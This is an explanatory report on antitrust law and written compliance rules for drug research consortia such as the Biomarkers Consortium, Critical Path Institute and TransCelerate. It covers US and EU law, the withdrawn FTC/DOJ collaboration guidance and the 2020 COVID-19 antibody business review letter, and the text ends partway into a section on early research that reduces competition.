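# Antitrust compliance guidelines and meeting protocols in drug research consortia

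## Why antitrust law reaches the meetings of drug research consortia

Antitrust guidelines in a drug research consortium are written rules on what rival companies may discuss while they do research together. A consortium here means a standing body through which competing drug companies, often with universities and public agencies, carry out joint projects. Most pair their guidelines with a meeting protocol, which is a routine for agendas, attendance, discussion and minutes. The rules exist because competition law covers what competitors agree in a scientific committee as well as in a sales office. Scientists who meet every month to compare methods can easily drift into discussing trial dates, budgets and product plans.

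### Three consortia

The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), an independent tax-exempt organisation, runs the Biomarkers Consortium. It launched the consortium in 2006 with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs; and PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies. The FDA has taken part ever since. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease or of a drug's effect, such as a protein in the blood. The NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation* credits the consortium with 35 validated methods, materials or measures, 26 therapies that advanced with the help of its tools, and support for ten FDA guidance documents. These counts come from the NIH, which is a partner in the consortium.

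The Critical Path Institute is a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, founded in 2005 to act on an FDA programme for modernising how companies test drugs. Its staff manage the consortia it hosts, each devoted to one disease or testing problem. Companies join the consortia that interest them, alongside academics and patient groups, and staff of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency advise. In its Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, companies shared methods and animal data on early signs of drug injury. In 2008 both regulators accepted seven markers of kidney damage from that work for use in rat studies.

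TransCelerate BioPharma, a nonprofit, is closer to a pure industry body. Its 18 members are all drug makers, and health authorities collaborate from outside. It works on how companies run clinical trials rather than on the biology of disease. It began in 2012 with five initiatives and, by its own count, has delivered more than 600 tools and resources. Its members spend more than $130 billion a year to bring new medicines to market, so a careless exchange in one of its working groups could affect much of the industry.

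### Agreements between competitors

The main US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 statute that prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only when two or more firms act together. A drug company that decides alone to abandon a diabetes trial has not broken section 1. But if it abandons the trial because a rival promised to stay out of asthma over dinner after a consortium meeting, both companies may have broken it, even without a signed agreement.

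Some agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal "per se". The two federal enforcement agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), listed the main types in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000): fixing prices or output, rigging bids, and dividing up customers, territories or lines of business. Once a court finds such an agreement, it does not consider the firms' reasons or any benefits, and the DOJ prosecutes hard-core cartels as crimes. If two insulin makers agreed on next year's list price in the corridor outside a biomarker workshop, the agreement would be illegal and they could be prosecuted, however valuable the workshop was.

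Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Suppose the same two insulin makers jointly pay for a study of whether a protein in urine gives early warning of kidney damage. A court would compare competition under the agreement with what it would probably have been otherwise. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016), a law review article on drug industry collaborations, lists the factors that usually matter: the parties' intent, how far the agreement limits their independence, what information they exchange, how long the agreement lasts, how much market power they hold, and how the public benefits. Proof of a bad purpose makes it easier to infer that an agreement is harmful, but a good purpose does not excuse a harmful one.

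Most joint research passes this test. The agencies wrote in 2000 that most research agreements between competitors help competition, and that they had brought relatively few civil cases against competitor collaborations in the previous two decades. A consortium's research plan poses less antitrust risk than what else its members do while carrying it out.

### Information as an offence and as evidence

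An exchange of information can be used against companies as evidence of a hidden agreement. If a delegate to a trial-design committee mentions that her company will charge the same for its new heart drug as the market leader does, and the leader then cancels a planned discount, a plaintiff will argue that the two companies reached an understanding in that conversation.

Exchanging information can also be unlawful in itself, even without an agreement on price. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), where makers of cardboard boxes had told one another their latest prices on request. It clarified in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not automatically illegal, so a court has to look at their likely effect. In a drug consortium, the equivalent might be five companies with rival cancer drugs telling one another each quarter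 how fast their trials are enrolling. Even if no company promises anything, each learns how much time it has before a rival reaches the market and can ease its own efforts accordingly.

In the 2000 document, the FTC and DOJ said they were more concerned about exchanges of information on price, output, costs and strategic plans than on other subjects. They also considered current and future plans more sensitive than historical information, and figures for a named company more sensitive than combined figures that conceal who supplied what. But the agencies accepted that a research venture often cannot work unless its members share technology and know-how. A consortium therefore cannot ban all sharing and has to separate what the project needs from competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public information that could lead a rival to change its prices, output, research plans or other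 competitive choices.

### Competition before there is a product

Under US law, companies can be competitors before they have anything to sell. They can compete in a research and development market, which older documents call an innovation market. It consists of the work directed at a particular new or improved product and the close substitutes for that work. For example, three companies testing antibodies against the same Alzheimer's target compete to be first and to be best, even if none of them has a drug on sale. If two of them agreed in a consortium meeting that one would wait for the other's results before starting its next trial, patients could lose a treatment or get it years later, even though no price had changed.

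The FTC and DOJ thought research collaborations were more likely to harm competition where regulatory approval makes it hard for latecomers to catch up, and where the partners already earn high profits from a product that the new research might displace. Both conditions are common in drug development. However, the agencies reasoned that companies find it hard to collude over research because they do it in secret and cannot easily check on one another. A consortium removes some of that secrecy when its members report their own progress to the group.

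Enforcement has been more limited than the theory. Contreras and Vertinsky point out that the agencies have used the concept of research and development markets mainly to challenge mergers, and that officials have disagreed about how far antitrust law should police research. In one of their examples, from outside medicine, the DOJ challenged the sale of General Motors' transmission business to a German rival in 1993, partly because it feared the sale would reduce research into automatic transmissions. The companies abandoned the deal. A consortium's lawyers therefore have a clear statement of the risk but few decisions that show which conduct is unlawful.

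### The European rule

Companies in these consortia also sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes similar rules. It prohibits agreements, decisions by associations of companies, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition, with an exception for agreements that benefit consumers and restrict competition no more than necessary. In a concerted practice, which is looser than an agreement, companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough, and that courts may presume that a company which stays in the market used what it heard there. A delegate who listens in silence while a rival describes its European launch plans therefore creates a problem for his employer. European law also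 has a formal exemption, which US law now lacks, for joint research between competitors whose combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent and who meet its other conditions.

### "Precompetitive" is not a legal category

The drug industry calls research "precompetitive" when it thinks the work gives no single firm an advantage. Companies and public agencies use the word as though it settled the antitrust question. As far as Contreras and Vertinsky could determine, no US antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance, consent decree or court decision had ever recognised or tried to define precompetitive activity, and neither the courts nor the agencies had treated it as exempt. They do not argue that early research is usually harmful, but they object that the label draws attention to the stage of the work when its legality depends on its effect. Companies may therefore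 feel safe in an early project that suppresses competition, and may avoid a later one that would plainly help patients.

Their case studies show that the term "precompetitive" came to cover more kinds of research over time. The SNP Consortium, formed in the late 1990s, mapped common variations in human DNA and made the map public. The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, formed in 2007, looked for genetic reasons why some patients react badly to certain drugs, which was closer to the products its members already sold. Both adopted written policies against exchanging competitive information and committed to open results. Contreras served as legal counsel to both, so the account of their precautions comes from someone who helped design them.

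The Accelerating Medicines Partnership went further. In 2014 ten large drug companies joined the NIH, the FDA and several foundations to find promising drug targets for Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The FNIH, which runs the Biomarkers Consortium, managed the project. The NIH committed $121.5 million over five years and the companies $110.6 million. The NIH maintained that the project should raise no antitrust concern, because the research was early and the results would be free to all. Open publication reduces the concern, since outsiders can use the findings too, but does not remove it. Choosing a target is one of the main ways in which drug companies compete, and rivals that combine their research tend to pursue fewer independent lines of inquiry. One of the lines they don't pursue might have led to the best drug. Contreras and Vertinsky do not accuse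 the partnership of breaking the law. The example matters because the label "precompetitive" was used in place of an argument that the collaboration would not harm competition.

A consortium needs written rules even for basic science. If no exemption covers the whole project, its legality depends on what members agree to and what they tell one another, so the consortium has to set limits on both before the first meeting.

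### What notification gives, and what it does not

Congress has given research ventures some antitrust protection. It passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when American companies feared both foreign competition and antitrust suits. It extended the act to production in 1993, renaming it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, and to standards bodies in 2004.

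Under section 3 of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a court must judge the making and carrying out of a qualifying joint research contract by the rule of reason and may not treat it as illegal per se. The Act also lets a defendant recover its lawyers' fees from a claimant who sued frivolously or in bad faith. A consortium does not have to file anything to get either protection.

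The other protection limits damages, and a consortium must notify the DOJ and the FTC to get it. Private claimants who win an antitrust case ordinarily recover three times their loss. If the consortium has notified both agencies, they recover only their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. For a health insurer that proved $10 million in overcharges, the award would fall from $30 million to $10 million, before interest and legal costs. The 1993 amending law calls this a "single-damages limitation on civil antitrust liability".

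The procedure is simple, though its deadlines are easy to miss:

- Within 90 days of signing the written agreement, the consortium sends both agencies the names of the parties and the nature and objectives of the venture.
- One of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, within 30 days. The rest of the filing stays confidential outside legal proceedings.
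- The consortium files again within 90 days of any change in membership. A body that admits new companies and forgets to report them puts its protection at risk.

The agencies do not approve or reject a venture when they receive its notification, and nobody can later use their action on a filing as evidence for or against an antitrust claim. The cap applies only to damages, so the government can still investigate, sue to stop the conduct or prosecute a cartel. The cap also applies only to conduct within the scope of the notice. If a consortium filed notice of a project on kidney biomarkers, the cap would not cover a side conversation about the price of dialysis drugs.

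Congress also excluded some conduct from the Act's definition of a joint venture. Exchanges about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution fall outside the Act unless the venture reasonably requires them. So do most restrictions on a member's other research, unless they are needed to prevent misappropriation of the venture's results or a partner's proprietary information. Dividing a market with a competitor is excluded even if the venture needs it. Exclusion does not by itself make an exchange illegal, but it leaves the companies subject to ordinary antitrust law, under which the per se rule may apply and damages may be tripled.

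### Agency guidance since 2000

For more than twenty years, companies could also consult the agencies' 2000 guidance. FindLaw's *DOJ/FTC Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* summarises its two "safety zones", circumstances in which the agencies would not normally bring a challenge. The first covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of any relevant market. The second covered a research collaboration if at least three other independently controlled research efforts had the assets and the incentive to pursue a close substitute for its work.

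A consortium of four companies developing a treatment for a rare muscle disease would have been in the safety zone if three outside companies had the laboratories, skills and reason to pursue a comparable treatment. If two of those outsiders then joined, the consortium would have fallen outside the zone. The test suited small ventures better than industry-wide ones, because each large company that joins a consortium may be one fewer independent rival outside it. Safety zones did not protect price fixing or other per se offences, and in a paper on the zones the DOJ and its sister agency noted that they could still challenge conduct that fell within one.

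The agencies withdrew the document on 11 December 2024. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal and referred businesses to the statutes and case law. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported two of the reasons: the text did not account for newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms, and it risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, who voted with the majority, pointed to several later court decisions that the agencies had cited. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) accepted that the agencies should revisit their guidance from time to time, but objected to their doing so 40 days before a new president took office. The agencies had already withdrawn their health care policy statements, which had offered safety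 zones for some kinds of information sharing, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) notes, so drug consortia lost both sources of guidance within about two years.

Ferguson later became chairman of the FTC, and on 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance. The FTC requested comments by 24 April on which topics and technologies needed attention, naming information and data sharing among them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, asked for the return of the 20 per cent zone, a 25 per cent research zone modelled on the European exemption, and safe harbours for data-sharing arrangements that help competition.

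The revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about cooperation between AI companies in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December 2026. None of this changes the statutes or court decisions, and the 2000 text remains a useful account of how enforcers reasoned. But a consortium whose guidelines still cite the 20 per cent or three-rival test is relying on an assurance that the agencies have withdrawn.

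## What the consortia's written antitrust guidelines contain

None of the three consortia has an antitrust text that outsiders can readily consult. The Biomarkers Consortium once offered its written policy on its website, but no public copy appears to remain. The Critical Path Institute and TransCelerate do not appear to have published any antitrust rules. Outsiders can therefore learn more about who approves a project and which lawyers review it than about what members may not say in meetings.

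Some related organizations have published their full antitrust guidelines, which range from one paragraph to three pages. These show what such guidelines can contain, but they are not evidence of what is in the three consortia's own rules.

### The Biomarkers Consortium

The Biomarkers Consortium's *General Intellectual Property and Data Sharing Principles*, an undated companion to its antitrust policy, gives the policy's title as "Biomarkers Consortium Antitrust Policy and Guidelines" and notes that it is a separate document. No public source gives the policy's date, length or provisions on topics, agendas, minutes and breaches.

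In February 2010 David Wholley, then the consortium's director, described its governance to a cancer policy forum at the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. According to Wholley (2010), in *Precompetitive Collaboration in Biomedicine*, representatives and lawyers from the FNIH, the NIH, the FDA, PhRMA and BIO, the biotechnology companies' trade association, had negotiated the main policies in advance. These policies covered antitrust, intellectual property and data sharing, confidentiality, conflicts of interest, and the award of grants and contracts. Each project then needed only its own specific terms.

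This probably saved a lot of time, because lawyers for the consortium's contributing members, who by 2010 numbered 52, including 22 companies, could otherwise have reopened the same questions for every project. But Wholley's list does not include the DOJ, the FTC, or counsel for individual companies, whose interests the two trade associations represented. The FDA took part in the negotiations, but it does not enforce antitrust law, so its participation gave members no assurance about antitrust enforcement.

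Researchers encounter the antitrust policy when they propose a project. The FNIH asks them to contact the scientific manager for the relevant disease area, review the consortium's policies, including this one, and request a concept form. A steering committee then judges the concept on scientific importance, clinical relevance, regulatory impact, feasibility and fit with the consortium's goals; the listed criteria do not include antitrust risk.

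In the process Wholley described, the committee asked at this stage whether an idea was "pre-competitive", but legal review came later, with the full project plan. By then, scientists from several companies may already have compared their data and interests. A lawyer can still rewrite the agreement, but can't undo the disclosure of any information the companies have already shared.

The companion principles contain the only detailed provisions on antitrust that the consortium still has on the public record, along with some related controls on projects:

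- Participants must put their rules on ownership and licensing into a binding agreement. FNIH counsel must review it for antitrust compliance before the parties finally accept it.
- If a project uses existing data from several sources, participants consult FNIH antitrust counsel and combine the data as far as the antitrust guidelines require. The combined data should not reveal which company or institution supplied what.
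- Each project plan must define the project's scope and its beginning and ending milestones. It should also identify the existing data the project needs, which should be "limited and sufficient to achieve the goals of the project".
- Participants must disclose relevant patents by the time the plan goes to the executive committee. They remain free to challenge one another's patents, and companies that patent a new invention must offer research licences to outsiders as well as to their partners.

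The principles leave the degree of data aggregation to the participants, their lawyers and the "antitrust guidelines", so an outsider cannot tell what standard the participants must meet. Suppose five companies pool results from their diabetes trials to test a new blood marker. If the files show each company's results separately, every participant will learn how its rivals' drugs are performing. Combined data might validate the marker just as well without revealing that.

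The principles apply to members that pay annual dues and companies that contribute to projects. They also apply to academics, patient advocates and others who make substantial contributions and appear on a membership roster. Federal agencies remain subject to their own statutes and policies. Participants must follow a project's rules on patents and data to stay in it, so a company that concealed a relevant patent could lose its place. The principles contain no equivalent sanction for a delegate who reveals a launch date, though the unpublished antitrust policy may.

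### The Critical Path Institute and TransCelerate

The Critical Path Institute's public memorandum of understanding with the FDA, *MOU 225-15-017*, does not deal with antitrust. The two bodies signed it in April 2015. It names nine consortia and initiatives, including the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, and creates no binding obligations. The lack of antitrust terms is unsurprising because the memorandum covers dealings between an agency and a nonprofit, not among drug companies. Terms for the companies would more naturally belong in the agreements they sign when they join a consortium, and those do not appear to be public.

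*Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006), in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes one such term. Companies in the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium could patent the testing methods they developed together but had to give other members access, so that no company could shut out its partners. The term covers the use of the results but not what delegates may tell one another while producing them.

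The institute's consortia bring together many competitors. Its Patient-Centered Evidence Consortium, which develops ways to measure how patients feel and function, has 25 member drug companies, according to slides from C-Path (2026). Staff of the FDA and the NIH also take part.

Even less is public about TransCelerate. When ten companies founded it, they said in a press statement that they had "established guidelines for sharing meaningful information and expertise" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Commerce's *New nonprofit, TransCelerate, brings 10 biopharma companies together to accelerate drug development*). Those guidelines may have covered antitrust, confidentiality, project procedure or all three. TransCelerate's bylaws and participation terms do not appear to be public either. This matters because its work is closely related to members' trial costs and recruitment speed, which can be useful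 to rivals.

Companies of this size probably have written antitrust rules for their regular meetings. Outsiders cannot check what those rules cover, when the consortia last revised them, or whether the rules still rely on the agency guidance withdrawn in 2024.

### Other research bodies with partly visible rules

The IQ Consortium, which four drug companies founded in 2010, relies on the law firm Faegre Drinker Biddle & Reath to act as its secretariat, provide legal support and oversee compliance with antitrust law (BioPharm International, 2020). By 2020, the consortium had nearly 40 member companies, more than 1,700 participating scientists and more than 90 working groups. Daily compliance in so many groups probably depends heavily on the scientists who chair them.

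The IQ Consortium now lists 55 members. To be eligible, a company must be sponsoring at least one active clinical trial application for a new drug. Members exchange information about their practices through industry surveys and benchmarking, but the consortium does not appear to have published its antitrust rules.

Its members also use the word "precompetitive" broadly. *Precompetitive Collaboration Drives Pharma Industry Innovation* (Faul et al., 2020) applies it to collaborations that improve efficiency and make the improvement widely available to the public, for example by commercialising a new product. A scientist who relied on that definition could treat work close to the market as safe to discuss.

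People from AstraZeneca, GSK, Novartis and Pfizer set up the Pistoia Alliance in 2008, and it has more than 200 members. It advertises a "robust legal framework" for their joint work but does not appear to have published antitrust rules. It notifies the US agencies of changes in membership. PolicyRisk's *Pistoia Alliance Updates Roster, Antitrust Rules Unchanged* (2026) summarises a January notice that added eight members and removed six. Such filings help to preserve the cap on damages and show who belongs to the alliance, but they do not show how members must behave.

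The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI) is a nonprofit in which companies, universities and public bodies work on scientific questions about health and the environment. HESI says publicly that its antitrust policy and code of ethics prohibit all lobbying, which is unusual. US antitrust law does not require this, since it generally leaves competitors free to petition the government together. The ban probably protects HESI's reputation for neutrality more than it protects competition. HESI's board must also have at least as many trustees from universities and other public institutions as from its corporate supporters.

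Background material from HESI (2020) includes an antitrust statement covering the branches and institutes of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), to which HESI then belonged. The statement was evidently written for a group of organisations rather than for one research programme.

A consortium can also put its antitrust rules in the membership contract. The *Consortium Member Agreement* (2022) of MTEC, a medical technology consortium, has a separate article on antitrust compliance of no more than a page. Members accept the article when they sign, so a company that breaks it may be breaching its contract as well as the law.

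### Two complete texts

The PACT consortium at Tufts University studies decentralised clinical trials, in which patients take part wholly or partly from home. Its *Anti-Trust Statement* has four sentences and fewer than 100 words. In it, PACT describes itself as a "pre-competitive collaboration", commits to complying strictly with US antitrust law, and promises to publish its results and make its agreed definitions accessible. Participating organisations "agree to raise concern and collectively seek remediation" if there is any doubt about a discussion or activity. The statement has no date or named author.

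The Association for Molecular Pathology is a professional society for people who work on laboratory tests of DNA and other molecules. It is not a research consortium, but its members include competing laboratories. Its *Antitrust Compliance* (2023), a three-page policy written by M. Williams and H. Webster, covers conferences, committees, online platforms and informal contacts between members. The board approved the policy on 26 September 2023.

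The policy prohibits agreements on prices, agreements to limit output, and group boycotts. It then gives eight instructions on what members must not do, covering prices, salaries and contract terms, refusals to sell, boycotts, the division of markets or patients, profits and market research, and non-public sensitive information. If a conversation turns to an improper subject, members must leave and tell everyone why.

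Seven further paragraphs set out what members may do. For instance, they may discuss common problems and agree on joint positions to put to government. They may also share business data within legal limits. In general, sensitive data must not be current or forward-looking, members must submit the data only to an outside administrator, and the administrator must report them in anonymous, combined form.

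The table compares the provisions. A blank means no public information is available. "None" means the body's complete public text has no such provision.

| Body | Who drafted or negotiated the rules | Who must follow them | Barred topics | Role of counsel | Agendas and minutes | Doubts and breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers Consortium | FNIH, NIH, FDA, PhRMA and BIO | | | Reviews project agreements; advises on combining data | | |
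| Critical Path Institute | | | | | | |
| TransCelerate | | | | | | |
| PACT | | Participating organisations | None | None | None | Raise the concern and seek a remedy together |
| Association for Molecular Pathology | Two named authors; board approved | Members | Prices, salaries, output, boycotts, market division, profits, sensitive information | None; questions go to two executives | Agendas generally sent in advance; minutes record actions | Leave and say why |
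| IQ Consortium | | | | Law firm is secretariat and oversees compliance | | |
| Pistoia Alliance | | | | | | |

### What a short statement leaves undecided

A delegate at a PACT meeting might mention what her company pays a supplier for each home visit to a trial patient. The remark would be close to the subject of the meeting, because PACT exists partly to study the economics of decentralised trials. But her company's rivals may also learn from it what they could demand from the same supplier.

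The PACT statement gives the chair little help. Its commitment to obey the law does not settle whether members may mention their own costs or should send such figures to Tufts staff instead. An uneasy delegate knows she should raise a concern, but not with whom. The promise to "collectively seek remediation" is also awkward, because those deciding on the remedy would include the member who disclosed the figure and the competitors who heard it. No specific person has the authority to stop the discussion.

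The Association for Molecular Pathology's policy bars members from disclosing sensitive business information directly to one another and requires them to leave if such a conversation continues. A chair could cite these rules instead of arguing about what antitrust law requires.

The longer policy has gaps too. Agendas "generally" go out in advance, so a meeting can be held without one. Members take legal questions to the executive director or the director of operations, neither of whom has to consult a lawyer. The policy requires fair procedures for any disciplinary action but sets no penalty for improper disclosures.

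It would be even less useful in a drug consortium. If a delegate revealed that his company was about to pause a lupus trial, no item about prices, boycotts or territories would clearly apply. Members would have to rely on the general ban on non-public, competitively sensitive information, and a scientist may not recognise a trial delay as sensitive. The *ISTO Antitrust Guidelines* (2016) of IEEE-ISTO, which hosts technology industry programmes, prohibit discussing "unannounced product development". That wording is closer to what a drug consortium needs, though it would not cover every decision about a trial.

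A chair can read a short statement aloud in under a minute, and members are more likely to remember it than a long one. A consortium that adopts detailed rules and then ignores them may also give a claimant useful evidence. These are reasons to pair a short reminder with a fuller policy, but the reminder cannot replace the policy.

### Standard trade association text

Much of the wording in the Association for Molecular Pathology's policy seems to come from a common model that associations share. The notice of IIAG, a group outside medicine, contains the same commitment to comply strictly with "federal and state antitrust laws", a nearly identical warning about informal contacts, and the same phrase about anything that can "raise, lower or stabilize" prices. The policy of IADC (2024), an association of defence lawyers, has matching language on agendas and minutes, and the same instruction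 to "tell everyone why you are leaving".

Such models are easy to find. *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines*, an appendix to a legal handbook, has a placeholder for the association's name. Its users promise not to discuss prices "whether seriously or in jest", and a long list of pricing terms follows.

The lawyers' association added safeguards that the pathologists' policy lacks. Its members must make sure the minutes record their departure and must report the discussion to counsel. They should also consult their own antitrust lawyers if they have questions about their responsibilities. These safeguards take little effort and would fit easily into a research consortium's rules.

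Drug industry trade associations use the same basic list. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines* name collusion on prices, collective refusals to deal, the allocation of customers or territories, and limits on production. The *Competition law rules and procedures* of the ABPI, the British drug industry's association, apply to staff, visitors and guests, who can take questions to the ABPI's legal director. Including guests is useful in a research setting because an invited speaker from a company may never have signed a membership agreement.

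Consortia can reasonably use standard wording, since price fixing is illegal in every industry and tested wording is safer than improvised wording. But the usual list fits research consortia poorly because it assumes that members meet as sellers of existing products. Members of a research consortium meet to develop future products, and they may also write technical standards together.

The *Antitrust Compliance Policy* of SCRS, a society for the clinics and other sites that run drug trials, lists exclusionary standard-setting, certification and codes of ethics as sensitive activities, alongside group boycotts. It states that these activities may lead to investigations or litigation, though they are not usually prosecuted as crimes.

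The Biomarkers Consortium puts its public, research-specific provisions on combining data, limiting a project's scope and disclosing patents in its intellectual property principles. Anyone judging whether a consortium's rules are adequate should therefore ask for the project agreement and data plan as well as the antitrust policy.

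## Deciding what members may and may not discuss

A consortium can control discussion with a barred-topics list, which names subjects that members may not raise, or a permitted list, which names the only kinds of information they may exchange. Most industry bodies use the standard barred-topics list for sellers. Innovative Medicines Canada's *Competition Guidelines Regarding Meetings*, last reviewed in January 2025, bar discussion of prices and customers, as well as production costs, wages and "confidential future business strategies and plans".

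No item on that list names research. A company's next clinical trial would fall under "business strategies" at best.

### What the usual list misses

Drug companies that have no products on the market yet compete through decisions about which biological targets to pursue, when to run trials, when to abandon a programme, and how to use their manufacturing capacity. A rival that learns of one of these decisions early can change its own plans.

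Companies act on information about rivals' targets even when it doesn't help them choose better projects. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a study of more than 9,000 projects at the 15 largest drug companies over 17 years. It found that information about a rival's projects from before the rival had completed phase II trials made a company more likely to take a project into clinical trials, but the projects it selected were no more likely to win approval. Phase II trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. A delegate who mentions that her company has switched to a new target may therefore lead competitors to pursue that target instead of better ideas.

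Rivals also react when a company stops a programme. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined how companies with drugs in phase II responded to competitors' failures between 1997 and 2014. When the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology, companies more than doubled the rate at which they ended their own projects. A failure with the same technology in a different market raised the rate by 18 per cent, while a failure in the same market with a different technology did not change it on average.

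Trial timing matters because a company can save money by waiting for a rival's results. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, examines a 2017 US rule that led companies to report more trial results, and sooner. After the rule took effect, the median phase II trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700. Fewer than half of phase I trials led to another trial within a year, down from nearly 70 per cent. The economists acknowledge that other changes could explain these differences. But they also found that companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, a pattern that appeared only from 2017. This suggests that companies were waiting to learn from one another.

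Krieger and Cunningham et al. measured reactions to public news, so their figures do not measure the effect of a remark in a meeting. A private remark could have more effect because it comes earlier than public news and reaches only the companies in the room. Some of what companies learn from competitors' failures is also useful. Krieger estimated that without this learning, companies would have kept phase II trials running for 1,683 more quarters in total, and that it redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. A consortium that wants its members to learn from failures can ask them to publish the failures so that outsiders learn at the same time.

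A company's spare manufacturing capacity shows rivals how much more it could produce if prices rose. According to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange*, the European Commission generally considers capacity, costs, and plans to enter or leave a market to be commercially sensitive, along with prices and customers. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) notes that the Commission's examples of restrictions "by object" include exchanges about production capacity, commercial strategy and future product characteristics. An authority can punish a restriction by object without proving any harmful effect.

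Some general guidelines cover part of this. The *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines*, for instance, bar discussion of individual companies' capacity data and their plans for designing and producing products. A scientist would probably recognise a spare bioreactor as capacity but might not think of a trial date as a production plan. A research consortium's rules should therefore name targets, trial dates and stopped programmes in the words its scientists use.

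### The 2020 antibody letter

In July 2020 the DOJ reviewed a plan for six drug companies to share information about capacity, an exchange most lawyers would tell competitors to avoid. The companies (Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK) were developing monoclonal antibodies to treat COVID-19. These antibodies are laboratory copies of natural proteins that target a virus or other pathogen. Some of the companies already competed in biological drugs for conditions such as asthma and leukaemia.

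Few plants could make antibodies in bulk, and adapting one to a new antibody could take several months. Companies normally wait for promising late-stage results before they prepare a plant, but in the pandemic they wanted to find capacity before they knew whose drug would work. The DOJ cited an estimate that the United States would need at least 25 million doses, nearly half the number of antibody doses sold there for all diseases in 2019.

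Barnett (2020), in *COVID-19-Related Request for a Business Review Letter*, asked for the DOJ's view on the companies' behalf. In a business review letter, the DOJ states whether it presently intends to challenge conduct that a party has described to it. The request named three categories of information that the companies might exchange:

- Technical details of manufacturing facilities, including their potential capacity, the type of bioreactor, when they would be available and whether the company or a third party owned them.
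- Technical information about manufacturing processes, including those of contract manufacturers.
- The source and amount of available raw materials and supplies, but not their prices or commercial terms.

The companies also made six commitments:

1. They would exchange only information in the three categories.
2. They would not exchange information about the costs of inputs, the costs of production or the prices of treatments.
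3. They would not exchange information about whether to deal with particular customers, or on what terms.
4. Each company would decide independently whether to develop or invest in more capacity.
5. The exchanges would last only as long as the COVID-19 crisis required.
6. Any further collaboration would fall outside the business review letter.

These commitments restrict what the companies could exchange, for how long, and what they could decide together, except for the sixth, which only states the limits of the letter's reassurance. None of them mentions lawyers, agendas or minutes.

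Delrahim (2020), then head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, replied eight days later that the DOJ did not presently intend to challenge the plan. His letter added a seventh safeguard, that the companies would use the information only to help produce COVID-19 treatments. It too contained nothing about counsel, agendas or minutes, but the DOJ found the safeguards sufficient. The companies may well have had lawyers present anyway, so the letter shows only that the DOJ did not make its view depend on meeting procedure in this case, where the subject was narrow and the need urgent.

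The DOJ also interpreted the request more narrowly than it was worded. Barnett had written of "total potential capacity" at the relevant facilities, but the DOJ took this to mean only the capacity that each company had independently decided it could make available for COVID-19 antibodies. A figure for all antibody production would have helped rivals estimate one another's output of cancer or asthma drugs.

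The exchange excluded research and development plans, sales and marketing strategies, treatment prices, the commercial terms for raw materials, and capacity or output for the companies' other biological drugs. The DOJ allowed one exception. For quality control, a company could ask whether a plant was making anything that might contaminate the antibodies. Consortia can draft their own exceptions this way, keeping each one narrow and stating the need that justifies it.

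The DOJ applied the rule of reason and gave four main reasons for its conclusion:

- The likely result was more medicine, sooner. Exchanges about capacity can help competitors reduce output, but these companies wanted to increase it.
- Most of the information was technical, and each category appeared to match what the companies needed for large-scale production.
- Collusion over other antibody drugs was unlikely, because the companies would not reveal their total capacity or output and did not intend to commit all their capacity to COVID-19.
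- Each company still had a reason to develop its own treatment, because the plan did not include joint research.

The DOJ said it would have been concerned if the companies had agreed to move capacity away from other antibody drugs to raise prices. It would also have objected if the shift had left them dividing the market for a disease that several of them treated.

The letter applied for one year, after which the companies could ask for another. It relied on the companies' own description of their plans, and the DOJ acknowledged that its expedited review was less thorough than usual. The letter described the DOJ's enforcement intentions and did not bind courts or private claimants. Its reasoning draws heavily on the 2000 guidance, which has been withdrawn. A biomarker consortium should not treat the three categories as approved topics, but it can reuse the method of defining each category,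 stating its purpose, excluding neighbouring subjects and setting an end date.

### Early research that reduces competition

A consortium's project can itself break the law, even if members discuss only permitted topics at meetings. The six antibody companies kept their research separate, but consortium members combine some of theirs. Contreras and Vertinsky use several hypothetical collaborations to show how combining research could harm competition in a research and development market. These examples are two scholars' applications of the law, and no court has ruled on the facts.

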